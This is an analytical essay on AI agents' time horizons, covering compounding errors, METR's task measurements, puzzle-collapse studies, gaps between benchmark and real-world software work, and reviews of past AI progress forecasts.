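OpenAI's agents may fail at half-day research tasks because those tasks are more complex than small games. But complexity can mean the number of steps, how much the steps depend on each other, how many possibilities there are to search, or how vague the goal is. METR measures task length by how long people take to do the task, which reflects some of these kinds of complexity much better than others.

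| Kind of complexity | In the retailer's invoice job | How well human working time captures it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | The wrong date appears in twenty files instead of two | Well, as long as a person does each step |
| Dependence between steps | A wrong recalculation makes every refund wrong | Hardly at all |
| Size of the search | Many functions could have caused the fault | Only as far as the person had to search |
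| Vagueness of the goal | Nobody has said which invoices to correct | Only as far as the person spent time finding out |

Ten separate one-hour repairs take a programmer as long as one repair with ten linked one-hour stages. If an agent makes a mistake in one of those hours, it still completes nine of the separate repairs, but it may produce nothing usable from the linked one.

People and computers are hard to compare on tasks that involve search, because computers can explore some kinds of possibilities far faster. Epoch AI points out that a calculation like METR's, applied to chess, would have given the computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days, though the conversion from chess ratings to thinking time is speculative. METR's tasks contain few vague goals because a program has to score the results, and agents did worse on messier tasks even when the tasks were of equal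 length.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability $p$, the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, and any mistake ruins the job. The agent then completes $n$ steps with probability:

$$P = p^n$$

Setting $P$ to one half and solving for $n$ gives the number of steps at which the agent has even odds:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

The same calculation works for stricter success rates.

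| Success per step | Steps at 50% | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this argument in March 2023 against language models, which write one token after another. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a hopeful conclusion from the same formula. When mistakes are rare, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Improving from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step adds only half a point to the score on a short test, which looks like stagnation, but it raises the length from 69 steps to 138. METR's exponential trend would follow if developers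 halved the error rate once per doubling time.

The formula assumes that mistakes can't be corrected, which is wrong for most software work. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Learning to catch and repair mistakes can therefore extend the tasks an agent can complete as much as learning to avoid them. *LEAD* (2026) calls the lack of recovery the bottleneck in long reasoning.

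The other premise is that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its jobs and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, perhaps because those use a rule language it doesn't know. Its average success rate on the first step is 99%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 50% of 69-step jobs, but it completes 62%. Its success rate never falls below one half, however long the jobs get. Errors that cluster in certain jobs therefore lower the average less than the formula predicts, while errors that cause further errors lower it more.

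### Running totals

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

The first tests used models with 4 to 32 billion weights that had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest almost always got the first total right. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate, that would mean getting only about 95.5% of turns right, including the first, so the model must have become less accurate along the way. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no knowledge that the small ones lacked.

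The decline could come from the conversation's length or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even after a history without errors, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning, and their explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to continue a text as it has gone so far, mistakes included.

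Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. At turn 100, versions of Qwen3 trained to do this were about as accurate when all the earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. For the other models, deleting the history helped, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

In another experiment, the models got all the words at once. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each model's error rate were constant across steps, GPT-5 would have made one mistake in about 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 1,940. Their success rates per step would then differ by only 0.04 percentage points, even though GPT-5 could add up five times as many numbers.

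Written reasoning mattered here too, because without it even models with hundreds of billions of weights failed on more than six numbers. That limit has barely changed. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that the best models can reliably follow only five or six linked lookups when they have to answer immediately.

Keeping a running total is much simpler than repairing software, where an agent chooses among many actions and can often undo a bad one. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

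### Puzzles of growing size

*Faith and Fate* (2023) examined the same weakness in earlier models, using multiplication, logic puzzles and a task in which the model picks numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. From the list 3, 2, 5, 10, 7, the best choice is 3, 5 and 7, for a total of 15. Taking the 10 rules out the 5 and the 7, so the total can be at most 13. The paper also proves that errors accumulate as a calculation has more operations, whether they are side by side or in sequence.

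*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated the number-picking task with the full procedure in the prompt. Accuracy still fell as the lists grew, so the decline can't have come from not knowing the method. It matched a formula for small random errors that add up.

The best-known dispute began in June 2025 with a study from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to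 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at every size.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With eight disks, or 255 moves, the solutions in its reasoning were almost all wrong. A constant error rate per move doesn't fit such a steep drop, since it would predict 66% success with eight disks even if the model had solved the five-disk puzzle only 95% of the time. Models also reasoned for fewer tokens once the puzzles became too hard, although most were well below their token limits. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models fail to develop general problem-solving skills.

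Lawsen (2025) blamed the test instead in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the 12-disk Tower of Hanoi solution but not the 13-disk one, and some models had written that they would stop early to keep the answer short. In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues left out towers of more than 12 disks. They also showed that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40, too early for length limits to explain. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit.

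Lawsen was also right that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so models had scored zero on unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues now use only smaller versions. This does little to improve the results, because the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves to solve.

That result also shows that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude could make around 100 correct moves in a large Tower of Hanoi but only about four in the river puzzle. Lawsen notes that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while rearranging blocks requires choosing among many moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large river puzzles are also rarer on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

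Lawsen's last point matters most for software. When he asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. He ran few trials, though, and the models could have memorized such a well-known program. Shojaee and colleagues reply that allowing tools would defeat the purpose, like letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. That is a good reason to exclude tools when studying how a model reasons, but a forecast about software should include them.

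The newer results fit this division. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles and models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, again reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 symbolic problems of adjustable depth. Without tools, each model solved 3 of 100 problems at a depth of 127. At a depth of 255, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one and Opus 4.8 solved none. With tools, the success rate on deep problems was 88% (44 of 50). Models on their own are therefore still weak at long chains of exact steps, but agents can largely avoid this weakness when a program can carry out the steps. The weakness remains where each step needs judgment, such as deciding from a customer's letters which invoices are in dispute.

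### A constant failure rate

In real work nobody can say how many steps a task has. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore measures length in human working time and assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of it. Success then declines with task length $t$ like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, with the 50% horizon $h$ as the half-life:

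$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This explains why an agent that can do a day's work may not manage two days. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday and the same chance for Tuesday, it gets through both only 25% of the time. The formula also fixes the horizon at every other success rate. For 80%:

$$\frac{t_{80}}{h} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, Ord expects agents to reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%. With a doubling time of four months, the delay would be two years.

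Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close to this prediction, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's first set of tasks, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

The mismatch could come partly from noise or from the way a few failures on easy tasks flatten METR's curve. It could also mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps because the hardest part is understanding what to do. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopted this view in February 2026, after a new analysis had added a parameter $k$ to the formula:

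$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The failure rate is constant over the course of a task when $k$ is 1 and falls when $k$ is smaller. Estimates of $k$ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for the people who had done METR's tasks. When $k$ is 0.6, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.15. A ratio of 0.09 for Opus 4.5 would require a $k$ of about 0.48, but the estimated $k$ for Opus 4.5 was close to those for other models. Ord was puzzled by this and suspected there was too little data.

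A falling curve of this kind can also arise when the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent's overall 50% horizon is then 111 minutes and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The failure rate seems to fall because the longer successes come mostly from the easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025.

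Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of the kind METR fits can rule out a rising failure rate within tasks, and proposes using repeated attempts instead. If an agent fails at a constant rate, it is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long. In METR's data, leading models succeeded on both of two attempts more often than a constant rate would predict. For the typical leading model, requiring two successes reduced the chance of success only as much as making the task 30 to 45% longer. This suggests that the risk of failure rises faster than working time, the opposite of Ord's later view.

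The result held for all five leading models in METR's first data release, but for none of ten in the newer release when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. It also depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that longer tasks are not systematically harder or easier per minute. Even if the result is right, the reason may be that agents' mistakes lead to more mistakes, or that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Deciding between these explanations would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

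The choice of curve greatly affects estimates for work that needs high reliability. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, Ord's constant rate gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while a $k$ of 0.6 gives 37 seconds. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

### Whether long projects need new skills

None of these curves includes tasks that take people years. In his Second Thoughts essay about Google Docs and Scalyr, Steve Newman argues that such projects can't be treated as a long series of tasks. A programmer who finishes one part understands the code a little better, and may also have a new way to test it or a slight doubt about the design. Twenty such doubts can lead the team to rethink its approach, but they don't accumulate if a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory.

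Newman also describes skills that his smaller project hardly required. Scalyr's program ran on thousands of servers, and a seemingly minor change could slow it down. Engineers had to know which few places to measure, because recording everything would have produced too much data to handle. Multi-year planning meant identifying the plan's assumptions and testing them early. The team also benefited from examining how it worked and where it kept getting stuck.

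Newman quotes an unpublished forecast that takes the opposing view, arguing that an agent that can divide up a task, notice its mistakes and plan will handle longer projects by "applying the same skills over and over". Taken to an extreme, this would mean that an AI able to do every one-second task could run the whole economy. Epoch AI calls that absurd, because such tiny tasks would depend heavily on each other's context, and it would be hard to tell which one had caused a failure.

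The compounding formula helps clarify the disagreement, which is about whether an agent catches the same share of its mistakes on projects of any size. If it does, every improvement in that share extends the length of project it can complete, and year-long projects pose no special barrier. But some mistakes are typical of large projects, such as a design that breaks down when the number of customers grows tenfold. An agent that catches nearly all its mistakes in a week's work may have no practice in noticing these.

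The available evidence doesn't settle this. The horizons METR had measured by spring 2026 showed no barrier, but the longest, 16 hours, is far shorter than the task lengths in dispute. The port of Bun, about three person-years of work, is good evidence that length alone doesn't stop agents. But the port had an old program to follow and tests to catch mistakes, so it is poor evidence about projects like Scalyr.

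The barrier may also matter less for some kinds of work. A commenter with experience in language-model research replied to Newman's essay that projects in that field usually take three to four months and rarely more than nine. He considered them easier to divide than large software projects and expected AI to be able to automate medium-sized ones by 2028. If he is right, AI could speed up its own development well before it could run a company like Scalyr.

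Newman writes that he could never have built Scalyr in 2005, so the larger project required skills he didn't yet have. But he acquired them within a few years by learning on the job, at Google and then at Scalyr. The need for new skills would delay an agent that learned from its work as well as he did, but wouldn't stop it. An agent that couldn't learn this way would depend on its developers to train it for large projects, and they have few examples to train it on, because it takes years to find out whether a large project's early decisions were good.

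## From benchmark tasks to real software work

A programmer doing the retailer's invoice job has to ask the finance department what it wants, avoid refunding anyone twice and cope with colleagues who are changing the same code. Benchmarks leave out most of this. Lee observes in Understanding AI that benchmark tasks are usually well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. A high score can therefore overstate how much of the job an agent could do.

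### What the test tasks leave out

Witkin quotes five differences that METR listed between its original tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few tasks require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly, few penalise a single mistake, and the environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it.

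Witkin argues that METR should have led with its results for the messier half of its tasks, where no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Those results are more sobering, but the messier tasks were also longer, which explains part of the low success rate.

Witkin also objects to how METR got its human times. For HCAST, METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and they made 563 attempts. The original time-horizon study used 286 successful attempts at 97 of these tasks, or about three per task. METR paid by the hour, which he says rewarded slow work, but it also paid bonuses for speed. If a task took people four hours on average and the rate was $100 an hour, the fastest person earned a $600 bonus and a slow one earned $100 for each extra hour. Unfamiliarity with the code probably distorted the times more than pay did.

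Some of the tasks are also public. Witkin could identify 35 of the task families in METR's set, and 11 of them had published solutions. But leaving out the public tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by less than half.

### Developers with and without AI

In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

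Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, had a horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. That is compatible with the slowdown, because a horizon measures what an agent can finish alone, while the trial measured how long people took with AI help. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and the AI does it correctly half the time. If the developer has to start over after each failure, AI saves time only when prompting, waiting and checking take less than 30 minutes. For a maintainer who could do the task in ten minutes, those steps would have to take less than five.

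The trial was small, and people who already know a code base well probably gain the least from AI. The trial's result also didn't hold for long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the follow-up study published in February, states that newer models do materially speed up developers.

METR now considers this type of trial unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures only about 8%. METR therefore thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than the speed-up in its raw data.

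Many developers also have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task is no longer a very useful measure. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents in parallel, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

### Code that passes the tests

Maintainers can reject code that works, for instance because it is hard to read or does not fit the project's design. METR had maintainers review solutions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% would produce acceptable code for only about 40% of the issues.

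The results probably understate how well agents would do in practice, because human contributors normally get comments and revise their code, and these agents couldn't. OpenAI's audits also found that the tests can be too strict, so maintainers might have accepted some solutions that failed. Still, a forecaster can't use the unadjusted test score to predict when agents will fix bugs to the maintainers' satisfaction.

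### OpenAI's record of its own tasks

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often agents complete research tasks for its staff without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Earlier estimates, from September, had counted some work done with help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

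The type of work makes a large difference. The table combines figures from OpenAI, the Russian report and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The rows for communication, analysis and research infrastructure cover broad categories, while the other rows are narrower.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
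| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

Agents did worst on some of the work closest to software development. Task length could explain part of the difference, since answering a question may take minutes and building an environment may take days. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

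An agent that often fails can still be worth having. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These are opinions, and the developers in METR's trial misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their own work. But the researchers also used AI heavily, with a median of $2,400 per person per day in October at list prices.

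### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam compares such records with what benchmark trends predict. He estimates that the 80% horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He then projects the horizons that benchmark scores would predict, using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The projections are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

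Multiplying out gives projections of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, neither of which METR measured. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart Naam shows is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google. So a factor of about two in the OpenAI comparison comes from extending the trend to newer models, which may be right but is the point in dispute.

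The two sides may also measure task length differently. OpenAI describes its lengths as estimates of human work. If they refer to its own researchers, who know the code, they would be much shorter than METR's estimates for the same tasks. In METR's comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and dividing the 33-fold gap by those figures leaves a gap of about two to seven times. Naam considers this explanation, but he puts the difference at up to tenfold, which is smaller than the gaps he finds. A tenfold difference could still account for most of the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of a little over three.

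Staff also choose which tasks to give to agents. According to the Russian report, OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as models improved. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 30% of difficult ones. If routine tasks fall from 60% of the total to 40%, the overall success rate drops from 60% to 50%, although the agents are as good as before. The record would then understate real progress. It could also overstate progress if people learn which tasks agents are good at and stop delegating the rest.

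Success also means something different in the two records. People have completed most of METR's tasks, so those are known to be solvable. An employee can give an agent a task that is ambiguous or impossible, or the agent can fail because a tool breaks. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

But an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. The table starts with an agent that has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and METR's average slope, then makes a fixed share of tasks fail regardless of length.

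| Tasks that fail regardless of length | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 10% | 9.3 hours | 66 minutes |
| 15% | 8 hours | 30 minutes |
| 18% | 7.2 hours | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 6.7 hours | None |

When 18% of tasks fail for such reasons, the 80% horizon falls by a factor of 14 and the 50% horizon by less than half. A small mistake in Naam's adjustment could therefore change his ratio greatly. These failures still matter to a company that wants to run an agent unsupervised, but they are weak evidence of how long a task the agent can handle. Clearer instructions or more reliable tools might remove many of them.

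### Whether the gap is growing

More importantly, Naam claims that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. A constant 33-fold gap would delay forecast milestones by about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. If the gap grew, each later milestone would be delayed by more.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The midpoints of the two ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 39 minutes. Drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month gives the following horizons.

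| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data show fast progress at 50% success and almost none at 80%. Success rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve and put the 80% point at much shorter tasks. Naam's slow growth may therefore hold at 80% but not at 50%.

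The 80% row is also much less reliable. It describes tasks of about a quarter of an hour, yet both success rates come from tasks of at least two hours. If October's rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had been 43% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be under six minutes, and with 49% it would be 31 minutes. The same changes would move the 50% horizon only between 1 hour 35 minutes and 2 hours 42 minutes. OpenAI has data on other task lengths, which would allow a better estimate of the curve, but Naam's four-month window covers only about one doubling at METR's rate. Google published figures for a single period, which is too little to calculate a rate of improvement.

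Naam acknowledges that METR and the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had expected a gap between benchmark times and real ones. OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and MIT Technology Review found that people disagree about what this means, as Newsroom America reports. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the original METR paper's authors has explained why he thinks its central findings still hold despite the criticism.

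According to METR, the gap depends on the kind of work. Its *June 2026 progress report* says that agents at AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, as in rebuilding an existing program, finding security holes or making code faster, but are much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating what an opponent would do. Naam's figures rest on an average over all of a company's tasks, which mixes both kinds of work.

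### Work without a quick check

It may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right, so reinforcement learning has little feedback to learn from. This is a reason to expect slower progress on judgment than on coding. METR included some tests of judgment in its November report.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR does similar work every day, so the scorers knew what a good design looks like. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If both reports are true, a design can meet METR's bar without being useful in practice.

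In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No program can check whether such an argument is good, so the standard has to come from human judges. A model could lose points for having different tastes from the judges as well as for reasoning badly.

The evaluation designs are the better evidence about software work. An evaluation designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how the result could mislead, much as a software project lead has to decide what to build and foresee what will break. This evidence suggests that agents will still need a person to make such decisions at the end of 2026. But the ratings did improve within a year, which would be unlikely if training on checkable tasks did nothing for judgment.

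It is unclear how fast the models improved, because a doubling time can't be calculated from verbal grades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and that much more work is needed.

Gregory Lewis argues in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) that benchmark scores may only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another. On some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, even a low success rate would be transformative, and a higher one would add comparatively little. A steady rise in benchmark scores would then be weak evidence that useful ability is growing steadily. Time horizons partly answer this objection because hours of work are meaningful outside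 the test, but only if an hour of test work corresponds to an hour of real work.

### Adding the gap to a forecast

A forecaster can include both a gap in level and a difference in rate in the formula for extending a trend. If the benchmark horizon is $H_0$, the horizon on real work is $G$ times shorter, and the real horizon doubles every $D_r$ months, the wait for a real horizon of $H$ is:

$$D_r \cdot \log_2 \left( \frac{G H}{H_0} \right)$$

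There is good evidence that $G$ is greater than one. Maintainers reject code that passes tests, METR's timings come from people new to the code, and OpenAI's agents do worse on employees' tasks. The size of $G$ depends on the work, the success rate and whose hours are counted, so forecasters can't treat 33 as a constant.

The evidence that $D_r$ is longer than the benchmark's doubling time is weaker. METR did not find slower progress on its messier tasks up to May 2025. The rough curve through OpenAI's data gives a doubling time of five months at 50% success, somewhat longer than METR's 3.6 months, but changing one success rate by three percentage points could shift that estimate to anywhere between about four and eight months.

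The forecast can also start from OpenAI's October figures, which avoids having to guess $G$. A horizon of one working month is 6.2 doublings up from 2 hours 13 minutes. If each doubling takes four months, agents would reach that horizon in November 2028, a year and a half later than on the line from Opus 4.6's benchmark horizon. If each takes five months, they would reach it in spring 2029. If OpenAI's hours measure how long the work would take people who know the code, a month on its scale also contains much more work than a month on METR's.

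At 80% success, the same calculation gives late 2029 if the doubling time is four months, and about 2041 if it is the 19 months from the rough curve. The second date is unreliable because it depends on a three-minute difference between two extrapolated horizons. Success rates on OpenAI's tasks of five to thirty minutes would help settle the date more than another year of benchmark scores would.

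## How the forecasts have fared

Some of the dates forecasters gave for AI progress have passed, and others are close enough for an interim score. The scores below are based on what each forecaster claimed at the time. A forecast stays open until its deadline passes, even if the evidence so far favors one outcome.

### Mathematics scores in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. At the time, the best model scored 6.9%. Their median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and about 50% for 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, about what the forecasters had predicted for 2025.

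MATH was only a few months old, so the forecasters had almost no trend to extend, and they expected gradual gains from a low score. Scores instead jumped when Google trained a language model further on mathematical text, had it write out its steps and took the most common answer from many attempts. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the forecasters did. Models fell short of the forecast on only one of the four benchmarks he had asked about, a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

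### METR's seven-month doubling

METR's 2025 paper estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and added that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR forecast that if these results carry over to real software work, AI systems will be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*). The forecast can't be judged until early 2030, but anyone can already check the growth rate behind it.

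Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fitted a trend to the leading models released before February 2025 and compared it with METR's later measurements. All eight later models had longer 50% horizons than the trend predicted, and the median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 3.6. At seven months per doubling, that is about 13 months ahead of the trend. The eight results are not independent, because METR used the same tasks for all of them and because, once the trend was too shallow, later record-holders were likely to exceed it.

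METR's November results widened the gap. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. A seven-month doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 gives 6.5 hours for Astra's release in September 2026, about a sixth of a 40-hour week. The comparison is rough because the Astra figure is second-hand and METR has changed its tasks.

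Growth has stayed exponential, as METR assumed, but the rate it forecast was wrong. According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), the original publication also noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. That estimate proved more accurate, but it rested on only six data points, so METR had good reason to base its forecast on the longer series.

Second Thoughts read the study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of general AI. That was reasonable when the doubling time was seven months, but faster growth since then has removed much of that evidence. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and Ernest Davis called it "misguided" to predict future AI from METR's chart at all. They argued that a different but reasonable choice of tasks could have given GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds or 20 minutes instead of four minutes. If a different choice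 shifted every model's horizon by the same factor, it would matter little to the forecast, as with errors in the human times. They were right that the chart doesn't show which tasks an agent will be able to do.

Malo and colleagues also give dates that people can soon check. The trend since 2023, a doubling every 129 days, reaches a working week around December 2026 and a working month around September 2027. The trend since 2019 reaches them in November 2027 and November 2028. If Faisal's figure is right, Astra passed a working week about three months earlier than the faster trend predicts.

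### Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted how long the longest 50% horizon of any AI model would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that she started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours. Slightly fewer than two doublings in a year would give a little under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up.

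She abandoned the forecast within two months. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. It at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

If Astra had a time horizon of 40 hours in September and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best model at the end of December will have a horizon of about 85 hours. That is far above her January median and just short of her March guess. Her January forecast failed because she gave too much weight to the long-run rate. The March revision looks much better, although it relied on a single model whose horizon estimate had a very wide confidence interval.

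Cotra also predicted that if agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, they might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents acting as managers, because month-long work is easier to divide than an hour of debugging. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who don't know the wider context might take two months. Researchers may be able to test the prediction in 2027.

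### *AI 2027* as its writers graded it

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop up to the arrival of superintelligence in 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, compares the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace on 15 numerical predictions. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. This figure combines the predictions by category before averaging, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%.

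One group of forecasters predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. Both forecasts were too high partly because the test contained faulty tasks, which limited an agent without extra information to 83.6%. An agent could probably have reached either predicted score only with luck or memorised details.

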